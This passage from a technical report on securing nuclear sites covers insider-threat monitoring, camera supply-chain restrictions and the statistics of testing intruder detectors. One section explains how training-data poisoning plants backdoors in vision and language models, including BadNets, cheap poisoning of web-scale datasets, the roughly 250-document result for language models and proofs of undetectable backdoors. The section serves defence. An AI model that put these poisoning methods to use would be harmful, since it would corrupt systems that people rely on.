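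The US Department of Energy encountered the same problem when it asked for a study of lie detector tests for staff at its laboratories. The National Academies' summary of the findings, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), reports that a test sensitive enough to catch most offenders would also flag large numbers of innocent people, while a test that flagged few people would miss most serious offenders. According to the full study, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), managers have to choose between holding back the careers of many loyal employees and paying for investigations to find the few real threats.

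Badge records are at least firmer evidence than a lie detector trace, since they show that a particular badge opened a particular door. A site can also make a flag much more informative with a quick second check. Suppose comparing each flag with work orders and shift changes explains 95% of the innocent flags but wrongly clears 10% of the true ones. The 20 false leads fall to one, and the chance that a remaining flag is right rises from 4% to about 45%, but the process now catches 81% of insiders instead of 90%.

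Williams and colleagues describe a case that such a check would resolve. A student who works at the reactor starts visiting another research project at her professor's invitation, and neither of them tells security. The software flags her visits to the new area as a departure from her routine. If the professor had entered the change in a shared schedule, security could have closed the flag without questioning her.

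### What monitoring adds and what it can damage

The main argument for these systems is coverage. Baweja and colleagues point out that software can watch day and night without tiring and can combine signs from several sources. A technician might request access to a new area, download unusual drawings and start staying late. The access office, the computer department and the supervisor would each know about one of these changes, and none might seem important alone. Much of the data already exists, so a site may need few new sensors.

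Critics reply that nobody can show how well the software detects real insiders, because there are almost no real cases to test it on. Anomaly detection software can be trained without real cases, but testing it still requires them. Staged acts are a partial substitute. If a tool caught all 29 staged acts in a test, the site could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of acts like those. But a volunteer following a script may behave very differently from an employee with months to prepare. The difficulty extends beyond software. *Crafting a Self-Assessment Framework for Ongoing Evaluation of Insider Threat Mitigation Programs* (Noonan and Dunning, 2025) states that nuclear sites have no standard method for measuring how well their insider threat programmes work.

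An insider can also change their behaviour gradually. *MV-Gate* (2026), a study of insider detection in computer logs, describes such attacks as slow, with weak signals and long delays before detection. Software that keeps updating its baseline avoids flagging harmless changes in routine, but it may also come to treat an insider's gradual change as normal. A site can reduce this risk by keeping an older baseline for comparison and setting fixed limits. It can also check an independent record, such as the nuclear material accounts. Baweja and colleagues see promise in software that looks for slow theft in these accounts, because small losses are hard for people to find in a large database.

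Privacy is a harder problem, because the data that would improve detection are often the most intrusive. The Texas researchers anonymised their records and analysed staff by group, but note that a working system would use individual identities. A record of everyone's movements could reveal illness, friendships or union activity, and a manager could misuse it against a critic. Baweja and colleagues recommend collecting only data relevant to security, preventing their use for other purposes, and having an independent body check whom the system monitors. A site also needs a legal review before it switches the system on, since privacy law differs between countries.

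Monitoring may also discourage staff from reporting concerns. *Capability Building Progression of an Insider Threat Mitigation Program*, guidance for research reactors, describes a culture of reporting problems early as vital. Employees who see colleagues questioned over a late shift may stop reporting, or assume that the software will detect anything important. The National Academies warned that lie detectors could similarly create a false sense of security and drive away skilled staff who feared a false result.

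Supporters rightly say that door records are less prone to personal bias than colleagues' opinions, but colleagues also notice anger, debt or distress, which door readers cannot record. In an invented example, staff reports reveal half of insiders and software independently reveals 30%, so together they reveal 65%. If resentment of the software halves the share that staff reports reveal, the combined share falls to about 48%, less than the reports revealed alone before the software was installed. There seems to be no published measurement of this effect at a nuclear site, but managers could look for it by comparing the number of staff reports before and after installation.

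### Flagging events without scoring people

Baweja and colleagues give the fullest guidance on how a nuclear site should handle these risks. They sort AI tools for countering insider threats into six groups: identity and document checks, trustworthiness assessment, behaviour observation, impairment detection, access control and patrols, and nuclear material accounting. They apply seven principles from NIST's framework for managing AI risk to each group, covering accountability, fairness, privacy, security, explainability, safety and performance.

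Their firmest rule is that no site should use AI to predict who will become an insider, because insider cases are too rare, the data too sparse and the harm from false accusations too great. They are especially doubtful about software that gives people an overall trustworthiness score, whose performance they call a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle. They accept behaviour observation as a source of information, provided that a person investigates every alert before anyone acts on it.

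This rule is hard to reconcile with part of the Texas project, in which Williams and colleagues want to use departures from routine to measure "insider potential" and to prompt a response when it rises, before any malicious act. The same office of the US National Nuclear Security Administration sponsored both pieces of work. The base-rate calculation supports the stricter position. An investigator can check an alert that a badge opened a storeroom at 2 a.m. for the first time in a year with no matching work order, but has nothing specific to check when told only that an employee's risk score has risen to 87. That score may also affect the employee for years.

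For behaviour observation, Baweja and colleagues ask sites to define normal behaviour before installation and to decide who will receive each kind of alert. Each alert should separate what the sensors recorded from what the software inferred. At least two people with different backgrounds should review it, because the software may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour as suspicious. Sites should also keep ordinary observation by supervisors and colleagues, and run exercises to check that that observation still works.

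The report offers a way to manage risk but does not test any product. The published Texas data end in September 2023, and there seems to be no later public trial at a nuclear site. A plant considering such a tool can first run it on a year of its own records, including a refuelling period. This would show how many flags the tool raises, and how many of those can be explained by work orders and shift changes, before it affects any employee.

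## Vetting the hardware, software and pretrained models

A nuclear site can investigate its own employees, but it has little control over the people who designed its cameras, wrote its software or collected the pictures used to train its models. Any of them could leave a flaw in the product, by accident or on purpose. The site needs to know who supplied each part and who can still change it.

### Who can alter each part

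Even a test system can involve several companies. The layout that Russell planned in 2025 for Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), Sandia's fusion software, combined a radar and thermal imager from FLIR, a lidar from Aeva, video analytics from Evolon and the fusion code from Management Sciences. These companies in turn buy chips and reuse other people's software.

The learned part usually starts as a pretrained network, which another developer has trained on a general collection of pictures. The vendor or the site then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a smaller set, such as footage of the site's own fence.

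| Part | Who can alter it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and chips | Chip designer, factory, assembler, distributor | Hidden functions that no update can remove |
| Firmware, the camera's built-in software | Camera maker, or anyone who gains administrator access | Video sent elsewhere, or a disabled camera |
| Video management software, which records and displays the pictures | Vendor, installer, site administrators | Deleted recordings or changed alarm settings |
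| Pretrained network | Its developer, or anyone who repackages the file | Hidden behaviour in rare situations |
| Fine-tuning data | Vendor, labelling contractors, site staff | Planted or wrongly labelled examples |
| Updates | Any of these suppliers | A version that nobody at the site has tested |

Chips are the hardest part to check. The US Federal Communications Commission, which authorises electronic devices for sale, explains in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that a chip maker could add hidden logic that intercepts or reroutes data. Antivirus software and firewalls are generally not designed to find such logic, which may remain for the life of the device. Few sites could inspect a chip themselves, so governments have mainly restricted who may supply the equipment.

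### American restrictions on Chinese cameras

Since August 2019, Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 has barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. For the last three, the ban covers equipment used for security purposes, including surveillance of critical infrastructure. Since August 2020, Section 889 has also barred agencies from contracts with companies that use the banned equipment. A private nuclear operator is not an agency, but one that sells power to the government may fall under the contract ban.

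The FCC regulates the sellers through its Covered List, which names equipment that Congress or a security agency has judged an unacceptable risk. The list has included these five companies since March 2021. In November 2022 the FCC adopted rules against authorising new models of listed equipment. Older models stayed on sale until June 2026, when the FCC notice *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) banned their import and marketing too. For Hikvision and Dahua, this ban covers only equipment for the security purposes in section 889.

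The June notice suspended the ban for surveillance of critical infrastructure because a court had ruled in 2024 that the FCC's definition of that term was too broad. The July order narrowed the definition to systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. The new definition draws on a list of sectors that includes nuclear reactors, materials and waste, so a reactor's perimeter cameras very probably qualify. According to the law firm Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, the July rules took effect on 8 September 2026, which should have ended the suspension. The rules also stop the FCC from authorising new devices that contain a listed company's data-processing chips, whoever makes the rest of the device. This restriction does not yet cover software.

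A plant that already owns such cameras may keep using them, but the FCC refused to exempt spare parts and replacements. The plant should therefore plan to replace whole groups of cameras before they fail. New cameras can cause distribution shift, so the plant should also budget for retesting the video analytics and perhaps retraining them.

Hikvision opposes restrictions on equipment that the FCC has already approved, arguing that the agency cannot revoke authorisations for devices that meet its radio requirements. In December 2025, it asked a federal court to review related FCC rules. The FCC (2026) replied in an April brief that Congress had confirmed its power to consider national security, and that Hikvision had not shown it had standing to sue. *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says* (Dreid, 2026) reports Hikvision's answer that Congress never gave the agency power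 to take authorised equipment off the market. The case was still pending in late June.

### Removals in Britain and Australia

In November 2022 the British government told its departments to stop installing surveillance equipment made by companies subject to China's National Intelligence Law at sensitive sites. Most sensitive sites had never used such equipment, according to an April 2024 statement published by Parallel Parliament (2024). About half of the others had replaced it by then, and the government expected the rest to finish by April 2025. On 18 November 2025 the government announced that every site it had originally identified had finished replacing the equipment (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2025).

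In Australia, an audit requested by an opposition senator, James Paterson, found at least 913 devices in more than 250 government buildings, DW reported in 2023. They included intercoms, electronic entry systems and video recorders as well as cameras, according to SecurityWeek, so a site that checks only its cameras may overlook much of the equipment. The defence minister then promised to remove any that his department found. *Purge grows on China-linked CCTV devices* (Whinnett, 2023) reported that every department had decided to do the same. Public sources do not make clear whether all of them have finished. In July 2024 the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2024) ordered government bodies to look for foreign ownership, control or influence when they buy and maintain technology, and to list all their internet-facing systems.

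Both governments were dealing with their own buildings, so a private nuclear operator in either country has to ask its security regulator which rules apply to it.

### Known flaws and suspected spying

Security flaws in these cameras are well documented. In September 2021 Hikvision released a fix for a critical flaw (CVE-2021-36260) that could let someone on the same network take over a camera without a password. Products from companies outside China have serious flaws too. The FCC order cites some that Google researchers reported in 2023 in Exynos modems, made by the South Korean company Samsung. Such a flaw shows that an outsider could misuse a device, but it does not show that the maker or a government intended the flaw.

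The public arguments about state misuse are mostly about what could happen. The British rule is based on a law that could oblige a company to help Chinese intelligence. Paterson argued that Australia would have no way of knowing if its cameras were secretly sending data to China. Asia Business Daily's *"All Chinese-made CCTVs Removed"* reports that Australia's domestic intelligence chief was worried about where the data might go, not about the technology itself. The FCC relies on Congress's judgement and also cites a think tank's allegation of cyberespionage by companies on the list. None of these governments has published a case in which one of the cameras was used to spy on a nuclear site. Hikvision rejects the claim that it is a security threat, and China's foreign ministry criticised Australia's decision.

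A nuclear operator can still reasonably avoid these suppliers, because it could not easily detect such misuse and can buy other cameras. But changing suppliers addresses only the concern about state control. The new cameras will have their own flaws and need the same updates and network protection.

### The same camera under another name

In white labelling, one company makes a product and another sells it under its own brand. The practice is common and usually lawful, but it makes a ban on named manufacturers harder to apply. If the second company obtains its own authorisation, the FCC receives no statement that links the two products. If investigators find a flaw in one product, they have no quick way to find the versions sold under other brands.

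In February 2024, for example, security researchers disclosed that hackers could view video from doorbells made by Eken. According to the FCC, a company called Converge Beauty obtained new authorisations for electrically identical doorbells twelve days after a commissioner wrote to retailers about the problem. Converge Beauty did not have to submit new test reports, and Eken employees had signed its application.

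A case involving security cameras ended less clearly. In Compliance Magazine reported that the FCC had accused Luminys, an American supplier, of obtaining authorisations for two devices for mobile solar trailers without disclosing that Dahua made them. The FCC withdrew the action in January in *Luminys Systems Corporation* (2026). According to SecurityInfoWatch's *FCC Clears Luminys Equipment, Ends National Security Review* (2026), the agency had confirmed that Dahua's US company no longer existed and that Luminys had stopped selling Dahua-branded products. In *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co., Ltd* (2026), issued in February, the FCC proposed a $188,491 penalty against Dahua for failing to submit contact details for its subsidiaries and affiliates on time.

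The name on the case is therefore weak evidence of origin. A buyer should ask the seller to state in writing who designed and assembled the device, who made its main chips and who writes its firmware. For a large order, the site can have a specialist open a sample unit and check its chips and firmware against that statement.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Even a camera from a trusted maker may run a model of unknown origin, and that model's training data may have been poisoned. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something wrong. It may make the model worse in general or create a backdoor, which Eggers and Sample describe as behaviour that stays correct until a particular trigger appears. Their example is a face reader that works well for almost everyone but identifies an outsider as an employee when a certain feature is present.

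In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a backdoor into a street sign classifier. The classifier worked normally, except that it mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a special sticker. They then retrained the network for a different task, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. Fine-tuning a downloaded network on local footage may likewise leave a backdoor in place.

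Later studies measured how little access an attacker needs. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated that someone could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large picture collections, or 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million, for about $60. This was possible because the collections listed web addresses, and the picture at an address can change after the list is made. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could create a simple backdoor in language models of different sizes, the largest more than 20 times the size of the smallest. If vision models behave similarly, a very large training set is not safe merely because any poison would be a tiny share of it.

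An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor because the trigger is not in the test. If q is the share of test pictures that contain it,

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on ordinary pictures + q × accuracy on pictures with the trigger

Suppose a model is right on 97% of ordinary pictures and always wrong when the trigger appears. In a test of 10,000 pictures without the trigger, it scores 97%, the same as a similar model with no backdoor. If one picture happens to contain the trigger, the expected score falls only to 96.99%. Adding more test pictures of the same kind would not make the backdoor show up in the score.

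Specialist scanners look for the backdoor directly. Some search for a small change that makes the model put many different pictures in the same class. Others compare the model's internal numbers with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. Developers can try to remove a backdoor by retraining the model on clean data or deleting parts of the network that stay inactive on ordinary pictures. These methods work best on the kinds of trigger their designers expected, and there seems to be no published trial of them on a perimeter detector.

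Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor that no practical test of its outputs will find. Scanning may therefore reveal a backdoor but cannot prove that a model has none. A site gets stronger protection by controlling where the model comes from and keeping a second sensor that does not depend on it.

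Attackers can still get into most systems more easily through a weak administrator password than by poisoning training data. In 2020, Eggers and Sample judged attacks on AI systems possible but much less likely than simpler cyber or physical attacks, though they expected attacks on AI systems to become more common within three to ten years.

### Six checks, in order

The first check is an inventory, since a site cannot protect or update parts it does not know about. The hardware and software lists should name each component's maker, origin and version. The model list should record who trained the network, on what data, who fine-tuned it and which alarm threshold it uses. It should also include a checksum, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters it. In July 2026 the FCC proposed that companies seeking authorisation submit hardware and software lists. It estimated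 the cost at up to $10,000 for a piece of hardware and less than $5,000 for a program, and thought that about half the equipment already met the proposal. A nuclear buyer can reasonably ask for such lists now.

The site should accept only signed updates. A digital signature shows that an update came from the holder of the vendor's key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but an attacker inside the vendor could still get a harmful update signed. Both the program and the model file need signatures, and the site should keep the last approved version in case it has to undo an update.

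The third measure is to put cameras and analytics on a network with no route to the internet or the office computers. This makes it much harder for a camera to send pictures out or for an outsider to reach it. But isolation does not close all five of the routes into nuclear systems that Eggers and Sample list: wired connections, wireless connections, portable media, insiders and the supply chain. A maintenance laptop can carry malicious code into an isolated network, and an attacker can activate a backdoor in the model by putting its trigger in front of a camera. Isolated equipment also misses automatic security fixes, so someone has to bring them in by a controlled route.

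Retraining on controlled data comes fourth. The site or a trusted laboratory should record where each clip came from, limit who can change the labels, and have a second person check a sample. Training a network from scratch on such data removes any backdoor in the downloaded model, but few sites have enough footage for that. Most will have to fine-tune a pretrained network and accept some risk that a backdoor remains. If a model keeps learning after installation, anyone who can influence what the sensors record may also influence what it learns. Freezing the model and approving each retrained version separately is safer.

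The site should then run an acceptance test and repeat it after every update, including firmware changes that seem unrelated to detection. It can stage new crossings, and it can also run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every decision that changed. Suppose both versions are right on 97% of 10,000 clips, but the new one gets 100 clips wrong that the old one got right, and gets another 100 right that the old one got wrong. If the new errors are mostly on clips of people crawling, the site should reject the update even though the overall accuracy is the same.

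Finally, the site needs rules for vendor access. A vendor's engineer who can change the detection model has the power of an insider, even when working from another country. The site should open a connection only for an agreed job, have an employee watch the work, and keep a log that the vendor cannot edit. The engineer should make the change on a test copy first. The contract should include these rules, because a vendor may otherwise insist on a permanent remote connection as a condition of support.

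Even a site that does all this may miss something. Case Lackner and Zarka advise highly digitalised nuclear facilities to put reliability and quick recovery ahead of the unrealistic aim of preventing every attack. Guards therefore need a practised way to cover the perimeter fence when the site has to switch off a suspect model.

### Sandia's prototype code and its uncleared developer

In September 2025 most of DMA's code was still in development and not ready for a cyber vulnerability analysis, according to Russell. The developers had written it in Python, a language that suits quick prototypes. They planned to move it to a sturdier language such as C++ or Rust during the 2026 financial year, then apply NIST's process for managing cyber security, privacy and supply chain risks before the vulnerability analysis.

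A plant would therefore install a different program from the one that produced the published detection results. The method may be the same, but a rewrite can introduce errors in timing, rounding or the order in which the program handles sensor hits. Sandia has many days of recorded sensor data, and running both versions on that data would show whether they raise the same alarms.

Russell plans to repeat the baseline tests after software changes. They consist of a walk, a run and a dragged metal ball at each of 11 positions. These 33 crossings only check that the system works. If it senses all 11 crossings of one type, that shows with 95% confidence that its probability of sensing that movement is at least 76%, well below the NRC's 90% goal. The rewritten program therefore needs the full set of tests.

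Russell expects that any vulnerabilities found in DMA will probably be classified as secret. Management Sciences, the small company that wrote the code, has no security clearances, so the people best able to fix a flaw may not be allowed to know what it is. Russell planned to raise this with the classification office early in the 2026 financial year.

Each solution has a drawback. The company could obtain clearances for a few programmers, but this takes time and the work would then depend on those few people. Cleared staff at Sandia could make the repair, but they would have to know the code well enough not to break something else. Sandia could also tell the company what to change without explaining why, but an experienced programmer might work out the flaw from the request.

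Before signing, a buyer should make sure the contract names cleared people who can repair the software and gives them the source code and the tools to build it. The contract should also state how quickly they must act and who will support the product if the company closes. Until a repair arrives, the plant needs another way to protect the affected stretch of fence, such as a separate sensor or extra patrols.

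## Measuring how often a learned sensor detects an intruder

Plant staff need to know how often a new or rewritten detector will respond to an intruder. They find out by crossing the zone themselves and counting the alarms. These crossings measure only sensing, not how well operators judge the alarms.

### What 30 crossings without a miss can show

A sensor that detects 95% of intruders would still detect all 30 crossings in a 30-crossing test about one time in five, so a perfect score does not prove that a sensor never misses. Testers therefore work out the lowest detection rate that would still give the sensor a realistic chance of a perfect score.

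If the true probability of sensing is p and the crossings are independent, the chance of n alarms in n crossings is p^n. The lower bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 0.905 for 30 crossings and 0.918 for 35. The second figure, rounded, is the 92% that Russell gives for each type of movement in Sandia's desert test. A claim of 90% requires at least 29 crossings, a claim of 95% at least 59, and a claim of 99% at least 299.

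The 95% describes the method, not the particular sensor. A site that always uses this rule will overstate a sensor's performance in at most one case in 20.

One miss makes the test much longer. The calculation then has to include every way of missing once in n crossings:

p^n + n × (1 − p) × p^(n−1) = 0.05

To support 90% with one miss, the site needs 46 crossings. With two misses it needs 61.

Some components never get that many tests. For those, the Sandia and NRC staff report *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) recommends the adjusted Wald interval, which gives a low value, a high value and a best estimate. In the report's illustrative table, a microwave sensor that fails two of 20 tests has a best estimate of 86%, with a range from 67% to 98%.

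The two methods give different answers for the same data. For 30 alarms in 30 crossings, a common version of the adjusted Wald interval, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, has a lower limit of about 86%, compared with 90% from the other method. Part of the difference arises because the interval allows for error in both directions. A buyer comparing two sensors should check that both vendors used the same method.

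### The NRC's two testing schedules

The NRC's 1997 guide describes two acceptable schedules. Under the first, guards cross every zone at least once a week, in varying order, and every crossing should raise an alarm. These crossings show only that the equipment is working. Twice a year, and after every outage or repair, testers also run a performance test. They find the weakest spot in each zone, work out which way of crossing is most likely to go undetected there, and make 30 crossings using all the movements that apply. All 30 should raise an alarm. If one doesn't and technicians find no fault, the testers add ten more crossings.

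The second schedule replaces the simple weekly crossing with a demanding one at the weakest spot. If these crossings raise 50 alarms in 52 weeks, the zone needs no half-yearly test. After three misses, the site discards the results and starts the count again. Repairs and outages still require the full performance test.

The table gives the guide's pass marks and the lower bound that each one supports.

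| Crossings | Alarms needed | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 90.5% |
| 40 | 39 | 88.7% |
| 50 | 48 | 87.9% |
| 52, one a week | 50 | 88.4% |

Only the first row supports the guide's goal of 90%. The others fall slightly short, and the extra attempts make it easier for a weak sensor to pass. A sensor that detects exactly 90% of intruders has a 4% chance of passing at 30 crossings. If the site may extend the test to 40 and then 50 crossings, the chance rises to about 14%. The NRC's 2023 draft revision keeps the same pass marks.

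Good sensors also fail the first stage quite often. A sensor that detects 99% of intruders has about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one of 30 crossings. On a perimeter with 20 zones of such sensors, testers would make 600 crossings every six months and could expect about five zones to need further crossings.

The weekly schedule spreads the tests over a year, so it covers more kinds of weather, which suits a camera. But it is slow to reveal a sudden loss of performance. If a faulty update cuts the probability of sensing an intruder to 70%, the third miss in a zone comes after ten weeks on average.

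### Three quiet days for one alarm a day

Nuisance alarms need a different formula, because testers count them over time and not per attempt. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of r a day, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing none in T days as e^(−rT). Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that a quiet recording leaves plausible:

r = 3.0 ÷ T

For Sandia's 28-hour (1.17-day) desert recording, this gives the limit of 2.6 alarms a day mentioned earlier. To show that a zone meets the goal of one alarm a day, a site needs three days without an alarm. It needs 4.7 days if one alarm occurs and 6.3 days if two occur.

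The same reasoning applies to longer recordings, such as Sandia's single-zone test, which had 20 alarms in 23.9 days. The upper bound on its alarm rate is 1.2 a day. The zone may well have met the goal, but the recording is not enough to establish that.

These are the shortest possible times, because they assume a constant rate. Suppose a zone averages two alarms a day over the year, but all of them come on 20 stormy days. Three days picked at random have an 84% chance of all being quiet, whereas the formula gives 0.25%. This is a statistical reason for the NRC's advice to collect alarm data for a full year.

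Combining zones causes a similar error. Twenty zones that stay quiet for one day provide 20 zone-days of data, which would put the average alarm rate below 0.15 per zone per day, but one zone beside a pond could still exceed the limit every summer evening.

### Why learned sensors strain these assumptions

The formula for staged crossings treats each crossing as an independent sample of the intruders the site might face. In practice, the testers are often a few guards in the same uniform. Suppose three guards make ten crossings each, and the detector either always or never responds to a particular person. Thirty alarms then amount to only three independent successes, and the lower bound on the detection probability falls from 90% to 37%.

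Real detectors lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction:

effective crossings = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

where m is the number of crossings per person. With ten crossings each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, 30 crossings are worth about 11, and the bound is about 76%. Sites rarely know the correlation, so the practical answer is to recruit more people, of different heights and builds and in different clothes, and have each cross once or twice.

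Weather makes test results correlated in the same way, since a detector that misses one person in fog will probably miss the next. The NRC's guide recommends that testers visit zones in random order, so that no zone is always tested in favorable morning light. This makes comparisons between zones fair, but tests run in a clear week still don't show how well the detector works in fog. The guide also suggests testing in bad weather.

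An average would still be the wrong measure, because adversaries can choose when and how they cross. The NRC presumes in its regulations that they are "determined and knowledgeable". Pooling Sandia's 140 alarms in 140 desert crossings would give a lower bound of 98% on the probability of detection, but only for an intruder who picks one of the four movements at random. Russell's separate figure of 92% for each movement is therefore the right one to use.

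Testers following the guide attack the sensor's weakest spot, which for a microwave link an engineer can often find from the shape of the beam and the ground. An engineer can't find a trained model's weakest case this way, because it may be an unusual combination of posture, clothing and light that nobody on the site would guess. Testers can search for such combinations with ordinary crossings, and a later section covers tests by people who are trying to evade the detector.

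The formula also assumes that the sensor stays the same. A microwave link changes only through wear and adjustment, but an updated model may have different weaknesses even if the camera has not changed.

### Scoring the worst condition

A stratified test divides the crossings into groups by movement, weather, light and distance, and scores each group separately. Here is an invented example for one zone:

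| Condition | Crossings | Alarms | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, clear | 60 | 60 | 95% |
| Crawling, clear | 30 | 30 | 90% |
| Walking, fog or heavy rain | 30 | 30 | 90% |
| Crawling, fog or heavy rain | 30 | 26 | 72% |
| All together | 150 | 146 | 94% |

The site should base its plans on the fourth row, even though the total looks comfortable. It could also compensate for the weaker result in that row, for instance by sending out extra patrols in fog.

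Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Four movements in three kinds of weather make 12 combinations, and 30 crossings of each come to 360 per zone, or 7,200 for a perimeter with 20 zones. A screening round cuts the number per zone to 150. Testers make five crossings of each combination, pick the three combinations with the worst results, and make 30 new crossings of each of those three. The screening crossings should not count toward the final score, because their results decided which combinations to test.

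Five test crossings will usually reveal a serious weakness but may not reveal a moderate one. If the sensor detects 60% of intruders in some condition, the chance of at least one miss in five crossings is 92%. If it detects 80%, the chance is 67%. Where misses are rare, testers can rank conditions by the detector's scores, since a score barely above the alarm threshold also suggests a weakness.

A vendor may offer results from other customers as a substitute for local testing. Results from held-out sites, whose footage was not used in training, are much better evidence than results from the training sites. But the number of sites limits the conclusion more than the number of crossings does. If the detector met the goal at all five held-out sites, the same formula gives 95% confidence only that it would do so at 55% or more of similar sites. A plant can use such results to choose a product,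 but it still has to test the detector at its own fence.

Testing probably has to cover each stretch of fence too. Sandia's fusion software doesn't use separate zones, but Horowitz expects that differences in ground, sun and wind around a real site will make it necessary to test each segment before the NRC has confidence in the system.

Someone other than the developer should run part of the tests. In its guide, the NRC asks that novel sensors be tested by both the licensee and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it helped develop the fusion software, so a buyer could reasonably ask for a different tester.

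### Monitoring drift and retesting after changes

Between formal tests, routine patrols can show how often the detector responds to a person. Suppose guards pass through a zone four times a day, and the detector normally responds 98% of the time. It will miss about one pass every two weeks. If its detection rate falls to 85%, it will miss about four a week, and staff should notice the decline much sooner than they would from a single weekly test crossing. Guards walk upright in familiar uniforms, so the site should occasionally have someone crawl through the zone as well.

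The software can also track its score for a standard walk and the brightness and sharpness of the empty scene. A slow fall in the score or a change in the image may appear before the first miss. These changes do not measure the probability of sensing, but either can trigger a test.

The NRC's guide requires a performance test after repairs and outages. For a learned sensor, a sensible list of triggers is longer:

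| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New model, threshold or confirmation time | Replay recorded crossings, then stage new ones in the worst known conditions |
| Camera moved, replaced or refocused | Full performance test of the zone |
| New building, fence or vegetation in view | Screening round by day and night |
| First snow, or other weather not yet tested | Screening round while it lasts |
| Drift in scores or missed patrols | Standard crossings at once, and a full test if any fail |
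| Outage or repair | Full performance test |

Replaying recordings takes little effort and gives a useful bound on how many detections a new version loses. If the old version raised an alarm on 600 recorded crossings and the new one does too, then with 95% confidence the new version misses no more than 0.5% of the crossings the old one would detect. This result covers only the conditions in the recordings. It also assumes that the live camera feeds the model the same kind of picture, so some new crossings are still necessary.

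If a vendor updates its model every month, repeating 30 test crossings in each of 20 zones after every update takes 7,200 crossings a year. This workload is another reason to freeze the model and accept only one or two tested updates a year, with exceptions for urgent security fixes.

Updates also affect how a site combines old and new test results. Byrum and colleagues suggest giving recent tests more weight, for example 60% for the current year and 40% for the year before, which is reasonable for a sensor that ages slowly. But if the site replaced the model in January, last year's tests measured a different detector and should get almost no weight unless replay shows that the two versions behave alike.

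### Carrying the estimate into a vulnerability assessment

The test result becomes one input to the vulnerability assessment, which estimates how likely the whole protection system is to stop a defined adversary. Analysts first define the targets and the threat, then measure the system's parts, and finally evaluate attacks against it. Byrum and colleagues express the result as

probability of effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

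where neutralisation means that the guards defeat the intruders after reaching them. They also add a factor to the detection formula, the probability that the sensor's signal reaches the person who assesses it:

probability of detection = sensing × transmission × assessment

In the invented test, the camera sensed 26 of 30 crawling intruders in bad weather, or 87%. If 99% of its signals arrive and operators judge 95% of those correctly, the probability of detection at the fence is about 0.82.

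The building door behind the fence has an ordinary switch, with a detection probability of 0.95. In Byrum and colleagues' sample data, assessing an alarm and alerting the guards takes 53 seconds, and the guards need another 140 seconds to get into position, for a total of 193 seconds. An intruder still needs 240 seconds to finish from the fence, but only 150 from the door. Only detection at the fence leaves the guards enough time to respond, so the probability of interruption is at most 0.82. Counting detection at the door as well would wrongly raise it to 0.99.

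Suppose the plant adds a barrier inside the door that takes 60 seconds to break through. An intruder at the door now has 210 seconds of work left, so detection there becomes timely and the probability of interruption is 0.99. Improving the camera's sensing from 87% to 95% instead would raise that probability only to 0.89. The barrier also makes the plant less dependent on the uncertain estimate of the camera's sensing. If sensing is really at its lower bound of 72%, the probability of interruption is 0.68 without the barrier and 0.98 with it.

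However, the margin at the door is only 17 seconds. The sample times are 75th percentiles, so a quarter of assessments and a quarter of guard deployments take longer. A careful analyst would want a larger margin before giving the door full credit.

Testing and modelling practice differ somewhat on which figure to use. The NRC's acceptance test relies on a lower bound, whereas Byrum and colleagues want models to use actual performance rather than an upper or lower threshold. Both can be right, because the best estimate belongs in the main calculation and the lower bound belongs in a second run that checks whether the conclusion still holds. A manager also learns more from two figures than from one. For an invented facility, the report by Byrum and colleagues gives a 50% chance that effectiveness is at least 0.89 and a 95% chance that it is at least 0.75.

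Byrum and colleagues treat the weather at the time of an attack as random, but some adversaries can wait for fog. Where that is possible, the analyst should model an attack in fog as a separate scenario. Byrum and colleagues themselves reject averaging effectiveness across scenarios, because adversaries can pick the one that suits them best.

### Two layers that fail together

Vulnerability assessments often multiply the chances of missing an intruder at successive layers. Suppose two layers each detect 90% of intruders, and both leave time for a response. If they miss independently, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of intruders get past both, and together the layers detect 99%. But if both are cameras that run the same model, and whatever defeats one defeats the other, they miss the same 10% of intruders. Together they detect only 90%, and the calculation has understated the chance of a miss by a factor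 of ten.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. The general formula is

combined detection = 1 − (chance the first misses × chance the second misses if the first has)

If the second layer misses half of the intruders that the first has missed, combined detection is 95%.

To measure how often the second layer detects intruders that the first layer misses, a site can send the same person past both layers and record both results. Misses are scarce, so this takes many crossings. If the first layer misses 10% of crossings, about ten in 100 will test the second layer on a first-layer miss. If the second layer detects all ten, its chance of missing an intruder the first layer missed is at most 26%, at 95% confidence, and combined detection is at least about 97%.

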